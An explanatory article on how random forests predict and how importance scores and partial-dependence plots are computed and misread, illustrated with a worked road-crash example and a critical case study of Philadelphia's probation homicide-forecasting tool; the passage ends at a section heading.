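# Explaining and trusting tree-ensemble models in public-safety decisions

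## How random forests predict, and how their predictions are explained

A random forest is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by combining many decision trees, each of which sorts cases into groups through a series of yes-or-no tests. Leo Breiman gave the method its standard form in *Random Forests* (2001). Random forests are one kind of tree ensemble. Another is boosted trees, which are built in sequence so that each tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Public agencies use tree ensembles to forecast where crashes will happen, which people under supervision will commit violent crimes, and which buried pipes are hazardous.

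Anyone can follow a small tree that fits on a page, but a forest may contain five hundred large trees, and Breiman conceded that it is "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go". Analysts therefore summarise it with importance scores, which rank the variables by how much the model depends on them, and partial-dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one variable changes. Breiman proposed the best-known importance score in the 2001 paper, and Jerome Friedman introduced partial-dependence plots the same year, in work on boosted trees. Neither summary is enough by itself to establish what would prevent a crash, although both are easily misread that way.

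### A decision tree

In a fictional example, a highway agency knows the daily traffic, speed limit, and number of lanes for each of eight road segments, and whether a severe crash happened there in the past five years.

| Segment | Vehicles per day (thousands) | Speed limit (mph) | Lanes | Severe crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 50 | 2 | no |
| B | 5 | 30 | 2 | no |
| C | 6 | 55 | 2 | no |
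| D | 8 | 45 | 2 | no |
| E | 12 | 50 | 4 | yes |
| F | 14 | 35 | 4 | no |
| G | 17 | 45 | 4 | yes |
| H | 20 | 30 | 4 | no |

A tree begins with all the cases in one group, or node. The algorithm tries every variable and every cut point, and keeps the split that leaves the two new nodes least mixed. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual measure of mixture is the Gini index:

G = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of cases in the node that have the outcome. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, interpret the index G as the chance of mislabeling a case drawn at random from the node if its label is guessed at random in the proportions found there. G is 0 when all the cases have the same label and 0.5 when they are evenly split.

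Two of the eight segments had a severe crash, so the index starts at 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. A cut at 10,000 vehicles a day puts A to D in one node, with no crashes and an index of 0, and E to H in the other, with two crashes among four segments and an index of 0.5. Each node holds half the segments, so the average index after the split is 0.25, a drop of 0.125. The best cut on the speed limit, at 40 mph, would have lowered the index by only 0.075. A cut on the number of lanes would have lowered it by the same 0.125 as traffic, because the four busy segments are also the four-lane ones. We assume the software breaks ties by choosing the column that comes first, which here is traffic.

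Segments A to D need no further splitting. Among E to H, a cut at 40 mph separates the two crash segments from the other two and takes the index from 0.5 to 0. The finished tree amounts to one rule: predict a severe crash where traffic exceeds 10,000 vehicles and the limit exceeds 40 mph, and no severe crash anywhere else. (When the outcome is a number, such as a count of crashes, the algorithm reduces the variance within nodes instead, and each final node predicts the average of its cases.)

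The tree classifies all eight segments correctly, but this is unremarkable because a tree that can keep splitting will fit almost any table, including any chance patterns in it.

### From one tree to a forest

Breiman's remedy was to grow many different trees and combine their predictions. For each tree, the algorithm draws cases at random, putting each one back after drawing it, and typically makes as many draws as there are cases. Some cases therefore appear more than once and others not at all. At each node, the algorithm picks a few variables at random and looks for the best split among only those. Biau and Scornet report that it usually picks about the square root of the number of variables when the forest predicts a category, and a third of them when it predicts a number. The algorithm does not prune the trees. To predict a new case, the forest takes the majority vote of its trees,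 or their average if the outcome is a number. The standard package in the R programming language grows 500 trees by default.

With three variables to choose from, some trees grown on the road table would have lanes on offer at the first split but not traffic, and would split on lanes. Restricting the choice in this way can make a single tree worse. It pays because errors that differ from tree to tree tend to cancel. For forests that predict a number, Breiman proved, provided the trees are right on average, that

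error of the forest ≤ ρ × average error of a tree

where error means mean squared error and ρ is a weighted average of the correlation between the errors of two trees. Trees that all err together gain nothing from voting. In one experiment Breiman used sonar recordings, 208 cases with 60 variables, and varied the number of variables on offer at each split from 1 to 50. Beyond about four the trees stopped getting more accurate but grew steadily more alike, and the forest's error crept upward. The gain over single trees can be large or moderate. On a set of vowel data the average tree misclassified 30.4% of cases and the forest 3.4%; on German credit records the figures were 33.3% and 24.4%.

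Each tree's sample usually leaves out some segments, called the tree's out-of-bag cases, which can be used to test it. With eight segments, the chance that a given one is never picked in eight draws is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%, and in large data sets it is about 37%. To estimate the error of the whole forest, the software predicts each case using only the trees that did not train on it, then compares the prediction with what happened. Breiman cites earlier evidence that this estimate is as accurate as one from a separate test set as large as the training set. But the estimate comes from the same pool of records, so it does not account for changes in next year's roads or in how crashes are recorded.

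### Impurity importance

The oldest kind of score comes straight from the growing of the trees. Each split lowers the Gini index by some amount, and the variable used for the split gets the credit:

impurity importance of variable j = (1/M) Σ w(t) × ΔG(t)

M is the number of trees. The sum runs over every node t, in every tree, that splits on variable j. w(t) is the share of the tree's cases that reach the node, and ΔG(t) is how much the split reduces the index. Biau and Scornet leave out the factor 2 in the index, which halves every score but does not change how the variables rank.

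In the road tree, M is 1. The split on traffic applies to all eight segments and lowers the index by 0.125, so traffic scores 1 × 0.125 = 0.125. The split on the speed limit applies to half of the segments and lowers the index by 0.5, so the speed limit scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Lanes score 0. The scores add up to 0.375, which equals the index before any split, because the tree sorted the segments perfectly. By this measure, the speed limit is twice as important as traffic.

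These sums use only the cases that grew the tree. A split that fits a coincidence in those cases adds to its variable's sum like any other split, and such splits are more likely for variables with many possible cut points.

### Permutation importance

Breiman's 2001 score tests the predictions instead. Leave the fitted model exactly as it is, shuffle one column of the data so that each case receives some other case's value, and see how much worse the predictions get:

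permutation importance of variable j = average of L(y, f(x with j shuffled)) − average of L(y, f(x))

The model is f, a case's variables are x, and its true outcome is y. The loss L is a penalty for error, here 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. In a forest, the software shuffles the out-of-bag cases of each tree. The road example has a single tree and no held-out cases, so the computation below uses the eight training segments.

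Suppose we shuffle the traffic column, and A receives F's figure of 14, D receives H's 20, and E receives C's 6. The tree now predicts crashes on A and D, which had none, and misses the one on E. If the other five predictions stay right, the error rises from 0 to 3 in 8. Another shuffle could give a different error. In *xplainfi*, a software package for importance scores, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) therefore advise averaging over several shuffles. With only eight segments, we can easily average over all possible shuffles. Traffic matters only on the five segments with limits above 40 mph (A, C, D, E and G), and each has an even chance of receiving a figure on the wrong side of 10,000. The expected error is therefore 2.5 in 8, which gives traffic an importance of 0.3125.

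When the speed limits are drawn at random from the column, only the four busy segments can be predicted wrongly. Five of the eight limits are above 40 mph, so E and G are each wrong with probability 3/8, when they get a low limit, and F and H with probability 5/8, when they get a high one. The expected number of errors is 2 in 8, which gives the speed limit an importance of 0.25. The number of lanes again has an importance of 0, since the tree doesn't use it.

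So traffic now ranks above the speed limit, on the same tree and the same data. Both computations are correct. Impurity importance is higher for the speed limit because it separates the cases in the most mixed node. Permutation importance is based on the number of wrong predictions, and a false traffic figure can cause more of them. Anyone who reports that a variable "ranked first" should name the measure.

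### Shuffling a variable and removing it

A natural reading of a high permutation score is that the model could not do without the variable. That would be a different test. Drop-and-refit importance takes the column away, trains a new model on what remains, and compares the two:

drop-and-refit importance of variable j = average of L(y, f₋ⱼ(x without j)) − average of L(y, f(x))

The new model, f₋ⱼ, is trained without variable j, so it can learn to use other variables as substitutes. The formula for permutation importance instead uses the same model, f, twice.

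If the agency deletes the traffic column from the road table and retrains the model, the algorithm splits on lanes instead, then on the speed limit, and makes the same predictions for all eight segments. The agency could therefore remove traffic without changing the predictions for these segments, even though traffic has the highest permutation importance of the three variables.

Breiman recognized from the start that if two variables are identical and informative, a forest will use each about equally often, and shuffling either one will raise the error, but adding one to a model that already has the other gains nothing. Breiman's diabetes data, with 768 cases and eight variables, came close to this. Shuffling ranked variable 2 first and variable 8 second. A forest that used only variable 2 misclassified 29.7% of test cases. Adding variable 8 reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding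 variable 6 instead, which ranked below variable 8, reduced it to 26.4%.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, found the same kind of gap in a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 variables. Temperature ranked high in importance when they shuffled it in the fitted forest, but near the bottom when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data, presumably because other variables carried much the same information. They argue against ever shuffling correlated variables in a fitted model, because the model then has to predict for combinations of values that were rare in its training data.

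The right importance test depends on what an agency needs to know. If it wants to know what would happen if its traffic counters failed and sent meaningless values to a model already in service, permutation importance estimates how much worse the predictions would get, since the model itself would stay the same. If the agency is deciding whether to stop paying for traffic counts, it would train a new model without them, so drop-and-refit importance is the relevant measure. Burk and colleagues describe this as a difference in target, where a score can describe one fitted model, the learning method that produced it, or the process that generated the data. Scores that involve retraining describe the learning method, and they take more computation because each variable requires a new model.

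Some statisticians would call a variable "important" only if it adds information about the outcome that the other variables don't provide. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes as a minimum requirement that a variable score zero exactly when it adds no such information. The paper also accepts that the right way to treat overlap between variables depends on the purpose. In predicting house prices, floor area and the number of rooms largely duplicate each other. Someone interested in what each adds beyond the other will want to give both lower scores, but someone who only wants good predictions may not.

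### Partial dependence, and explanations of a single case

Importance scores give no direction. A high score for the speed limit is compatible with more predicted crashes on fast roads, or fewer, or a peak in the middle. Partial dependence supplies the shape. Set the variable to some value v in every case, leave everything else as recorded, and average the model's predictions:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ with variable j set to v)

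The sum runs over the N cases. Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve.

In the road tree, the curve for traffic has one step. Setting every segment's traffic below 10,000 vehicles makes the tree predict no severe crashes, so the curve is at 0. Setting it above 10,000 makes the tree predict a severe crash on the five segments with speed limits above 40 mph, so the curve jumps to 5/8, or 0.625. The curve for the speed limit is at 0 up to 40 mph and at 4/8, or 0.5, above that. The curve for lanes is flat at 2/8, or 0.25.

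In the table, two of the four busy segments had a severe crash, a share of 0.5, compared with 0.625 in the plot. The plot's figure is higher because the calculation assigns heavy traffic to segments A, C and D, which are fast roads that actually carry little traffic. It does this to separate traffic from the speed limits that accompany it, but as a result, part of the curve is based on combinations of traffic and speed limit that do not occur in the data.

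The partial-dependence plot for traffic is the average of eight separate curves, one for each segment, and doesn't show how they differ. Hooker and Mentch describe such curves under their usual name, individual conditional expectation plots. Five of the curves jump from 0 to 1 at 10,000 vehicles, and the other three, for the segments with low limits, stay at 0 throughout, so no segment follows the average.

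Explaining a whole model is different from explaining one case. Traffic and speed limit both matter to the tree as a whole, but on segment B, with 5,000 vehicles a day and a 30 mph limit, raising only one of them, by any amount, leaves the prediction at "no severe crash". Both would have to rise to change it. On segment G, lowering either one is enough to change the prediction. An agency deciding whether to adopt a model needs explanations of the whole model. A person whom a model has marked as dangerous is entitled to ask about their own case, which a ranking of variables averaged over thousands of other people does not explain. Single-case curves explain it in part, as do SHAP values, which divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the variables.

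### Three questions

The word "importance" covers several ideas, and problems arise when a method suited to measuring one is taken to measure another. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish these ideas by what makes a variable unimportant. It may be that the model's output never varies with the variable, that the variable carries no information about the outcome, that it carries none beyond what the other variables carry, that the best achievable predictions are just as good without it, or that intervening on it leaves the outcome unchanged. They prove that these definitions are equivalent under certain conditions and give examples in which they differ. For a public agency, the list reduces to three questions: what the model uses, what is associated with the outcome in the data, and what would change the outcome.

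Permutation importance and partial dependence both address **what the model uses**, which is a question about the software. The road tree uses traffic and the speed limit and ignores lanes. Knowing this justifies decisions about the model, such as checking the columns it relies on for errors, withdrawing it if it uses something the law forbids, or rejecting it if its main input will arrive too late to be useful. However, a model may still use a proxy for a forbidden variable when the variable itself scores zero. Lanes score zero in the road tree, but the traffic threshold reproduces them perfectly. Raskutti and colleagues therefore treat the search for such proxies as the separate problem of determining whether some other column carries information about the protected attribute that the remaining columns lack.

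Whether a variable is **associated with the outcome** depends on the records, not on how the tree uses it. Half of the four-lane segments had a severe crash and none of the two-lane segments did, so the number of lanes is as closely associated with crashes as the traffic threshold is. A variable can also show no association with the outcome on its own but be essential for predicting it in combination with another variable. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two fair coins and an outcome that occurs when they land differently. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it.

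Association is enough to justify decisions about where to inspect. An agency that can inspect only two segments this year can choose them from a forecast of where severe crashes are likely, without knowing why, so long as the patterns in its records persist.

Before an agency picks a remedy, it needs to know **what would change the outcome**, which depends on the effects of actions it has not yet taken. A variable can predict an outcome well even if changing that variable would not change the outcome. For example, Breiman grew a forest to classify 435 members of Congress as Republicans or Democrats from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the members' votes on one issue tripled the error, and a forest given only that vote misclassified 4.3% of members, about the same as a forest given all 16. But persuading a member to vote the other way on that issue would not change the member's party.

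This mistake is easier to make with roads. Changing the limit on segment G from 45 to 35 mph in the table switches the tree's prediction from a severe crash to none. But perhaps the fast segments run through open country, far from a hospital, and injuries there become severe because the ambulance comes late. Remoteness would then be a confounder, a factor that influences both the speed limit and the outcome, and new signs might achieve very little. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) make the general point that the change in a prediction when someone alters an input measures association. They work out conditions under which it identifies a direct cause, and unrecorded variables are a main reason those conditions fail.

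Partial dependence comes closer to an answer than an importance score does. Its formula is the same one that causal inference uses to adjust for confounders, which averages over the other variables as they occur in the population. If those variables include every confounder, the model is accurate, and the data contain enough cases of each combination, the curve can estimate a causal effect. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* explains that predicting the effect of changing one variable on another requires first finding the right set of other variables to adjust for, including their common causes. Adjusting for every available column can bias the estimate. For example, if the agency inspects both roads with high speed limits and roads that have had crashes, inspection is a consequence of both variables, and adjusting for an "inspected" column would distort the relation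 between them.

Even a well-adjusted partial-dependence curve can miss part of an intervention's effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial-dependence plots show natural direct effects on the model's output, the effects of changing one input while all the others keep their recorded values. Real interventions usually change other inputs too. For example, a lower speed limit may also reduce traffic by sending drivers to another road, but the plot holds traffic fixed.

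Researchers are trying to rank variables by their effect on the outcome. *FADO* (2026) presents a model trained on a large class of synthetic data sets in which the effect of intervening on each variable is known. Given a new table, the model estimates all the effects at once and aims to give variables with no effect a score of zero. Its rankings differ markedly from those of predictive methods, as expected if a variable's predictive value differs from its effect. To trust these rankings, an agency would still have to assume that its own records arose in a way the synthetic data resemble, which it cannot verify from the records.

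The surest way to learn a variable's effect is to assign the variable at random. Raskutti and colleagues explain that when chance decides which cases receive which value, the outcomes seen at each value match those that would follow from imposing it, so the association equals the effect. An agency that randomly chose which of its fast, busy road segments got a lower speed limit could estimate the effect on crashes from the crash counts alone, without a random forest.

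## Philadelphia's forecast of homicide by people on probation and parole

In 2005 Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked criminologists at the University of Pennsylvania to help it forecast murder. The department supervised about 50,000 people. Each officer typically supervised 150 to 200, so most people received little supervision beyond reporting once a month. In 2006 the department's clients made up more than 22% of the people arrested for murder in the city and 16% of the 406 murder victims. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes the random forest the researchers built for the department.

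The department wanted to use the forecast to decide where to spend its officers' time, not who went back to prison. People whom the forest flagged would become eligible for a special unit, where each officer had fewer than 20 cases and could offer therapy and job training. Association is enough for this decision, as it is for choosing which roads to inspect.

The forest predicts whether a person will face a charge of homicide or attempted homicide within two years of starting supervision. Berk and colleagues included attempts because a victim's survival depends largely on luck and medical care. They preferred charges to convictions because convictions come late and some cases collapse when witnesses don't come to court. But fewer than half of the city's murders appear to lead to an arrest, so some people with no such charge may have killed someone. Any pattern in the charges may also reflect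 whom the police catch.

### The price of a missed homicide

The data covered more than 66,000 cases that began between January 2002 and June 2004 and included information that intake staff already had, such as age, sex, race, criminal record and neighbourhood. Berk and colleagues drew 30,000 cases at random to train the forest and kept the rest to test it. Of the 30,000, 322 (about 1.1%) led to a homicide or attempted homicide charge, so a model that flagged nobody would be right about 99% of the time but miss every one of these cases.

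The researchers therefore asked officials how much worse it was to miss a future killer than to flag a harmless person. Officials were not very troubled by false alarms, because extra services might do good anyway. When pressed for a number, they settled on a ratio of ten to one.

Berk and colleagues wanted roughly ten false alarms for each missed case, so they changed how each tree's sample was drawn. In an ordinary forest, about one case in a hundred in each sample would be a homicide case. They instead drew separately from the homicide cases and from all the others, and set the size of each draw. Giving homicide cases a larger share makes more of a tree's final nodes predict homicide. They adjusted the two sizes by trial and error until the forest produced roughly the ratio they wanted.

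| Model and cases | Charged, flagged | Charged, missed | Not charged, flagged | Share of flagged people later charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, training cases | 1 | 321 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Random forest, out-of-bag cases | 137 | 185 | 1,764 | 7.2% |
| Random forest, test cases | 147 | 198 | 2,193 | 6.3% |

On the out-of-bag cases, the forest correctly flagged 137 of the 322, or 43%, with about 13 false alarms per hit. On the test cases, there were about 15 false alarms per hit. Berk and colleagues call the two results effectively identical and describe an eightfold improvement over the overall rate of about 1 in 100. Their counts give an improvement of six to seven times, so risk was still concentrated among the people flagged. The test cases began in the same 30 months as the training cases, so the test does not measure how well the forest would do in later years.

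The comparison with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, makes the forest look better than it should. The regression flagged only two people, as would be expected if it flagged only those whose estimated chance of facing a charge was above 50%. Almost nobody reaches that level when the outcome is this rare. The forest had the ten-to-one ratio built in. A fairer test would have flagged the 1,901 people with the highest regression scores, as many as the forest flagged, and counted how many of the 322 were among them. The forest might still have done better, because several of the relationships it found were far from straight lines.

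Berk and colleagues took 1,764 false alarms to 185 misses, a ratio of 9.5, as a sign that they had come close to the department's target cost ratio. But 9.5 compares how many errors of each kind the forest made, not how bad each kind is. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, as the officials said, the forest's errors total 1,764 + 10 × 185 = 3,614 units. Flagging nobody would miss all 322 cases, for a total of 3,220, so the forest is slightly worse than having no forecast. It breaks even only if a miss is as bad as about 13 false alarms (1,764 false alarms ÷ 137 cases caught). Officials who saw little harm in a false alarm could easily accept that ratio, but the people flagged by mistake might not.

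### What the forest relied on

Berk and colleagues computed permutation importance separately for the homicide cases. The forest missed 57% of them with all the variables intact and 69% after age was shuffled, a rise of 12 points, or about 39 more of the 322 people. Shuffling the age at first contact with the adult courts raised the miss rate by about 8 points, and shuffling the number of prior gun convictions raised it by about 6. Sex, prior violent convictions, total prior convictions and race followed, in that order.

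They then drew partial-dependence plots. Predicted risk falls steeply from age 18 to about 30 and is flat afterwards, with the youngest people about twice as likely to face a charge as those over 30. Risk also falls as the age at first adult-court contact rises from 12 to 30, then climbs gradually until 50. The predicted probability is roughly twice as high for people with ten prior violent convictions as for those with none.

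The strangest curve is for the number of African-American residents in a person's ZIP code area. It is flat up to about 20,000 residents, rises between 20,000 and 50,000, and then levels off. The rise multiplies the probability by about 1.25. Berk and colleagues considered whether the number stood for the supply of potential offenders and victims, but that would not explain why the curve levels off. The model already included the African-American share of the population, which mattered little, and median household income. The researchers suspected that the number stood for something else about the neighbourhood, such as concentrated poverty, and left the question to future research.

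### Whether the results "made sense"

A forecast does not need any of this analysis to work. Berk and colleagues said they produced the analysis because the department's acceptance of the tool depended partly on whether the results "broadly made sense". The direction and shape of the curves also had to make sense to the people who would rely on them.

This is a reasonable way to catch blunders, but not to decide whether to trust the rest of the model. If predicted risk had risen steadily with age, contrary to decades of criminology, someone should have checked whether the age column was coded backwards. The fall in risk with age was expected and reassuring. The rise in risk among people who first reached the adult courts after 30 was unexpected. Berk and colleagues suggested that it might reflect domestic violence, but didn't test the idea. They had no explanation for the neighbourhood curve.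 All three patterns stayed in the model, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against it.

The age curve is not evidence that the neighbourhood curve is reliable. For someone who lives in an area of 30,000 people, the point at 50,000 African-American residents is a prediction for a place with more African-American residents than total residents. Berk and colleagues tried to interpret the curve as the effect of the number of African-American residents with total population held fixed, but part of the curve is based on predictions for places that cannot exist.

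The curve is also based on few places. In *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, a later report on the department's forecasting, Barnes and Hyatt (2012) count only 47 residential ZIP codes in Philadelphia. The flat stretches could be ranges where the trees had little to split on. The age curve has a similar flaw, since it assigns an age of 18 to people who first reached the adult courts at 40. That flaw is easy to overlook because the age curve looks right.

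A pattern can also make sense and still be wrong. Much of what criminologists know about who commits crimes comes from arrests, charges and convictions, the same kind of records that trained the forest. If those records over-represent some groups, the forest's patterns will match the earlier research, and both will contain the same error. The count of hits and false alarms on the test cases is a better reason to trust the flags, and the plots don't add to that evidence.

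Berk and colleagues stress that the plots are "solely descriptive" and that a random forest contains no causal model. But they add that the directions of the relationships agree with theories that would make them causal, which encourages readers to interpret the plots causally despite that warning. This did little harm here, because nobody can change a person's age or past convictions and the special unit's services were not based on the plots. Berk and colleagues propose a randomised trial to learn whether those services prevented homicides.

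Berk and colleagues cite simulations from 2007 showing that importance scores can be biased towards variables with many possible cut points. They reply that the descriptive meaning of the scores is clear, and that they would "probably not be seriously misled" by using them only to characterise the data. The first point is sound, because shuffling age does make this forest miss 12 percentage points more of the homicide cases, whatever led the forest to rely on age.

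The second part is weaker, because the scores describe the forest, and a bias of this kind can make the forest's reliance on a variable a poor guide to what the data contain. The ranking is also roughly what the bias would produce. The top three variables can take many values, while four yes-or-no variables, including whether the current offence involved a gun, are among the seven lowest. But sex has only two values and ranks fourth. Age probably does belong in first place, given the size of its lead and its agreement with other research, but the order further down is less reliable. Berk and colleagues used the scores for description, and the ranking also helped them win the department's acceptance.

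### How shuffling became removal

*Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees*, a 2017 Bureau of Justice Assistance digest for policymakers, summarised the study. It explains variable importance as the loss in overall accuracy "if a variable were not included in the model". That describes drop-and-refit importance, which involves retraining the model without the variable, but Berk and colleagues shuffled each variable in a forest that was already trained. The word "overall" is also wrong, because the published scores concern only the homicide cases, about 1% of the total.

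A policymaker who relied on the digest would conclude that a forest trained without age would miss 69% of homicide cases. Such a forest might do much better, since it could learn to rely more on age at first court contact and length of criminal record. The digest also repeats the old test of trust, calling the tool more credible because its top three factors "make sense as predictors".

*Black Box Justice* (Popp, 2017), a magazine feature about Berk's work, makes the same substitution for race, reporting that excluding race raised the error by about 2%. The confusion started in the original paper, where Berk and colleagues wrote that error rises by 2% if the information in the race variable is "removed from the forecasts". They suggested that citizens might accept this small loss of accuracy in exchange for a more legitimate process.

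The 2% appears to be a shuffling score, meaning the accuracy lost when the values for race are shuffled in the existing forest. If so, an agency that gave up race would probably lose less than 2%, because it would train a new forest without race, and the neighbourhood variables could partly take its place. The gain in legitimacy might be smaller too, because the new forest could still separate people by race through their addresses.

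### The tool that went into service

The homicide forecast is a different model from the tool the department eventually used. Barnes and Hyatt say that none of the early homicide models made live forecasts for incoming cases. This is hard to reconcile with the 2009 paper, also co-written by Barnes, which describes its forest as already screening new cases for the special unit.

The live tool went into use in March 2009 and sorts cases into three tiers. High risk means the forest predicts a serious offence within two years: murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime. Moderate risk means it predicts only lesser offences, and low risk means it predicts none. The department calculated that it could handle about 15% of its caseload in the top tier. When the researchers tried the ten-to-one cost ratio, the forest put far too many people in that tier, and after several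 rounds they settled on a ratio of about 2.6. The weight given to a missed crime therefore depended partly on how many officers were available.

The third version, installed in November 2011, has 500 trees and uses 12 variables. Barnes and Hyatt computed permutation importance for it in two ways. For all three tiers together, the number of previous stays in the county prison system ranked first, and scrambling it lowered accuracy by just under 5 points. For high-risk forecasts alone, current age ranked first, with a drop of more than 11 points.

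Three of the 12 variables were included because the department's leaders thought them "politically necessary" for defending the tool to others in the justice system. These variables, chosen so that the model would make sense, were the age at first juvenile offence, the number of serious charges in the current case and the number of past sexual-offence charges. *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (Ritter, 2013) quotes Barnes explaining that adding variables stakeholders cared about helped to win them over, even when criminologists expected little from those variables.

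The age at first juvenile offence, a variable added partly for appearances, helped decide who went into the strictest tier. In Barnes and Hyatt's own results, it was among the three least important variables overall, but scrambling it reduced accuracy on high-risk forecasts by 5.4 points. This seems to justify more caution about adding such variables than Barnes and Hyatt showed. They saw almost no downside, since a forest makes little use of weak variables.

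The tool also appeared more accurate on the cases used to build it than on others. In the out-of-bag estimate, 37.8% of high-risk forecasts came true within two years. When Barnes and Hyatt applied the same forest to 15,088 cases from 2001 that were not used in training, 20.9% came true. The share of serious offenders whom the forest correctly identified fell from 61.4% to 35.0%.

Barnes and Hyatt suggest that differences between the two groups may explain the drop in overall accuracy, but repeated entries for the same people in the training data seem a more likely explanation. The two groups had similar rates of serious offending, 9.7% in the training data and 8.9% in 2001. The 119,988 training cases came from 71,976 people, because many people started probation more than once. When a tree leaves out one of a person's cases, it may still train on another that has nearly the same criminal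 record and covers some of the same two years, which makes the left-out case an unfair test.

The second version of the tool fits this explanation. Its trees had about a seventh as many nodes in total, so they had less room to memorise individuals. Its overall accuracy was nearly the same in the out-of-bag estimate (59.7%) and on the 2001 cases (60.0%). Barnes and Hyatt did not test this explanation, but it is a reason to be careful with out-of-bag estimates when the same person, road or house appears in the data several times.

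Even so, the tiers do separate people by their risk of committing a new serious offence. After eight years, nearly 45% of the high-risk cases from 2001 had led to one, compared with 14% of the low-risk cases.

Officers objected to individual forecasts from the start. They would ask how someone with a serious conviction in another county could be low risk. The department's leaders insisted that staff follow the forecasts, and Barnes and Hyatt write that officers eventually accepted them, even if they did not trust them. Some of these objections were more useful than any ranking of variables because they identified facts that the model did not have. Such complaints led the department to seek juvenile records for the second version of the model. The department also began to search other states' records for everyone in the low-risk tier, and to move people with a history of sexual offending up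 to moderate risk.

### The trial of lighter supervision

The department did test one use of a forecast, which was to supervise low-risk people less closely. In 2007, as Popp describes, it took roughly 1,600 people whom an earlier model had forecast to be low risk and randomly assigned them to two kinds of supervision. One group had the usual monthly visits, with officers who each supervised 150 people. The other saw an officer every six months and phoned in a couple of times a year, with officers who each supervised 400 people. Reoffending over the next 12 months did not differ meaningfully between the groups.

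Because the assignment was random, the result measures the effect of lighter supervision. It supported the department's decision to reorganise. By 2012 the department was handling a caseload 28% larger with 15% fewer staff.

Everyone in the trial was low risk, so it cannot show whether lighter supervision would have been just as harmless for others, and therefore does not show that the forecast was needed to choose these people. It also does not show whether closer supervision of high-risk people prevents violence. Barnes and Hyatt reported that a trial with that group was under way. Ritter cautions that the project that built the tool had not examined the effect of supervision, and notes that people under closer watch may be caught breaking probation rules more often.

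### Race, addresses and secrecy

Charles Hoyt, the head of the department, told Popp that the department had left out of the live tool several demographic variables that would have improved the forecasts. Popp reports that the live versions dropped data on race and wealth but kept ZIP codes. This is only partly right about wealth, because the first two versions used the average household income and house value in a person's ZIP code area, according to Barnes and Hyatt. The third version replaced these figures with the ZIP code itself. In one West Philadelphia ZIP code, more than a quarter of cases got a high-risk forecast.

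Berk argued for keeping such variables. When Popp asked whether it was fair to restrict someone's liberty because of an address, Berk replied, "How many more homicides are you prepared to tolerate". He told City & State Pennsylvania (2016) that leaving race, and probably ZIP code, out of the planned bail tool would mean more errors in both directions, and that the choice was political.

The claim about errors is plausible, but a worse forecast leads to more homicides only if the supervision that follows a good forecast prevents them. Neither the 2009 study nor the low-risk trial had shown that it does.

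By September 2017 the department's tool no longer considered ZIP code and did not weigh race, Hoyt told The Philadelphia Inquirer for *How computers are predicting crime* (2017). But he would not provide a full list of its variables or release the department's annual assessments of it. Defence lawyers, and even the head of the city's public defenders' association, did not know which variables it used. Berk thought the secrecy was a mistake and insisted that there was nothing to hide. An advocate of pretrial reform asked whether a gain of perhaps 5% in accuracy was worth the loss of transparency, a question that makes sense only if a simpler model would be less accurate.

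The tool was still in use when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) called it a "black box" while covering a dispute over a state sentencing tool. In an early 2020 interview, Berk repeated that Philadelphia's algorithms used no ZIP codes or other location data. The Yale Class of 1964 reposted the interview as *Dick Berk ’64 in NY Times article on algorithms in criminal justice*.

The latest known account of the tool in use is The New York Times' *An Algorithm That Grants Freedom, or Takes It Away* (2020). It describes Darnell Gates, who left jail in 2018 and had to visit a probation office every week because of his high-risk rating. The visits later became less frequent, and nobody told him why. He first learned from the reporters that an algorithm had rated him.

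## Why importance scores favour variables with many possible splits

When Berk and colleagues defended Philadelphia's ranking, they cited simulations by Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007). Those simulations, reported in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, showed that a random forest can give a high score to a variable unrelated to the outcome simply because the variable has many different values. Strobl and colleagues were writing for geneticists, but the problem arises in any table that mixes yes-or-no columns with columns that take many values.

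### Simulations with a known answer

In real records nobody knows for certain which variables matter, so Strobl and colleagues generated their own data. Each data set had 120 cases, a yes-or-no outcome and five variables. One variable was a continuous measurement, and the others were unordered categories, like street names, with between 2 and 20 possible values.

| Variable | Ways to split the 120 cases in two |
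|---|---|
| Continuous | 119 |
| 2 categories | 1 |
| 4 categories | 7 |
| 10 categories | 511 |
| 20 categories | 524,287 |

In the first experiment, which Strobl and colleagues repeated 1,000 times, the outcome was a coin flip unrelated to any of the five variables. A sound measure should therefore score all five about equally, but impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous variable and those with many categories.

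Permutation importance averaged about zero for all five, as it should. However, its scores varied from run to run, most of all for the variable with 20 categories. An agency has only one data set, so in its analysis an irrelevant variable with many categories may score far above or below zero by chance.

In the second experiment, the two-category variable did affect the outcome. In the strongest version, the chance of a "yes" was 30% in one category and 70% in the other, but impurity importance still failed to identify the variable. Permutation importance did better, and the table shows how often it ranked that variable first. The last column covers a conditional inference forest, a modified random forest that Strobl and colleagues recommend.

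| Chance of "yes" in the two categories | Ordinary random forest | Conditional inference forest, sampling without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

A random pick from the five variables would be right 20% of the time, so the ordinary forest did no better than chance when the effect was weakest.

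The irrelevant variables also made the predictions worse. When the effect was strongest, the best possible rule would be wrong 30% of the time, while the conditional inference forest was wrong 34% of the time and the ordinary forest 40%.

### How extra splits raise the score

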